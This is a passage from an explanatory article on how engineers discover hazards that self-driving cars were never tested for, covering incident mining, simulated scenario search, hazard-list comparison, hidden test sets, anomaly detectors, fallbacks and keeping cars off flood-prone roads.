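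A more awkward assumption is that somebody has already chosen the types. If engineers file Cruise's crash under "collision with a pedestrian", it counts as a known type. If they sort reports by street, weather and minute of the day, every report is unique and the formula gives 100%. A sensible choice lies somewhere in between, but the designers have to make it, so their imagination limits the estimate as well as the tests. The count also leaves out incidents that nobody notices. And 0.4% of reports could account for a much larger share of the injuries.

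### Finding hazards before they do harm

**Incidents and near misses.** Waymo's automated critic reviews millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated miles for bad driving. Engineers can then turn one bad moment into many tests. 具身研习社 describes World Engine, a system from researchers in Hong Kong and their partners at Huawei and Tsinghua University, which finds dangerous moments in driving logs, rebuilds them as interactive scenes and generates variants. Variants of a closed-lane scene could change the speed, the position of the cones and the behaviour of nearby cars. The variants should also include ordinary driving, because fixing one fault can make the car drive worse in other situations. Recorded incidents are probably the most dependable source of hazards, since they really happened. But somebody has to face each danger first, and a critic tuned to recognise certain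 kinds of bad driving may miss others.

Open-ended search keeps any scenario that differs enough from those it already has and builds new ones from it, rather than looking for the worst crash. POET, a 2019 program from Uber's AI laboratory, did this with obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. It made new courses by altering old ones and kept those that were neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers it was training. The courses became surprisingly varied, but they consisted only of gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground, and POET could not have added ice however long it ran. Open-ended search is good at finding combinations nobody would have written down, as long as the simulator already contains their elements.

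**World models trained on general video.** A world model such as Waymo's can add elements from general video, which relaxes the limit on open-ended search. Users still have to request the tornado or the elephant, unless another program proposes it. Video also shows what a flood looks like better than it shows how deep the water is or how it affects a car's steering. A world model may therefore generate an event the designers had not listed but omit the physical effect that makes it dangerous.

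**Language models that propose hazards.** *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) links an approach like ScenGE's to ISO 21448. Its AI agents turn triggering conditions such as clutter, a narrow passage or a blocked view into layouts for a simulator. When the navigation software breaks a safety limit, the system flags the layout as an area 3 scenario for engineers to study. Language models are trained on descriptions of far more accidents than any design team has read about. If asked simply how pedestrians behave unexpectedly, a model would very likely have suggested a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Models are less likely to propose a danger that nobody has described. Their proposals also have to fit the simulator, and a long list of hazards is of little use until someone decides which to test.

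People who didn't design the car don't share all its designers' assumptions, so they may think of hazards the designers missed. Comparing hazard lists from separate teams also gives another estimate of how many hazards are still missing. Suppose one team lists 40 hazards, another lists 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, there are 100 in total. Together the lists contain 70 different hazards, so about 30 are missing from both. If the teams think alike, their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. There is good reason to expect teams to think alike. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program independently and ran a million tests on each version. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

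**Hidden test sets.** Keeping the scenarios secret stops developers from tuning the software to them, just as testing against an unfamiliar attacker reveals overfitting to one attacker. Scores become less reliable as the set is reused, even if developers see nothing else. Suppose a company submits 50 versions, each of which would pass 95% of all possible scenarios, to a hidden test of 1,000 scenarios. If their results vary independently, the best version will score about 96.5% by luck alone, which looks like nearly a third fewer failures. Replacing the scenarios regularly limits this effect. A hidden set can still miss situations that its creators did not imagine.

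### Recognising trouble on the road

Testing will miss some unfamiliar situations, so engineers also want the car to detect when it is in one. A detector might measure how far the current camera images are from the training data and raise an alarm when the distance exceeds a threshold. But unfamiliar situations, like crashes, are rare, so false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose that one minute of driving in 100,000 is unfamiliar, and that the detector catches 90% of those minutes but also raises a false alarm in one ordinary minute out of 1,000. In 100,000 minutes, it would raise about 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 real ones. Stopping for every alarm would be dangerous, but the detector would add little if the car ignored most of them. Uber also introduced its one-second delay because of false alarms.

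An unfamiliar scene may also look ordinary. A detector that compares images might not flag a closed lane with a few cones beside it. In both Tempe and the April flood, the car detected that something was there but then responded wrongly.

That depends on the fallback, which is what the car does once it recognises that it can't drive on normally. Under ISO 21448, the car can fall back to a "minimal risk condition", typically by stopping in a safe place. This is useful because the car can stop without understanding the danger. But no single response is safe in every situation. Stopping is wrong in rising water or in a fast freeway lane, and pulling over was wrong when a woman was under the car. Designers still have to foresee the situations in which a fallback will do harm, so this remedy is also limited by what they can imagine.

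Waymo also uses separate software that checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. It blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. This protects against some mistakes whose cause nobody foresaw, because the software only needs to detect that the path is bad. It helps less if both parts of the system misread the scene, for example if neither detects that a lane is closed.

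Companies can also keep cars away from places they may not be able to handle. After the April flood, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to avoid fast roads likely to flood. This effectively reduces a known risk, but it also limits service somewhat and requires a good forecast of where the danger will be. In May, with those limits in place, several Waymo cars encountered floodwater in Atlanta and one reportedly had to be recovered, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Waymo then paused its service in the city.
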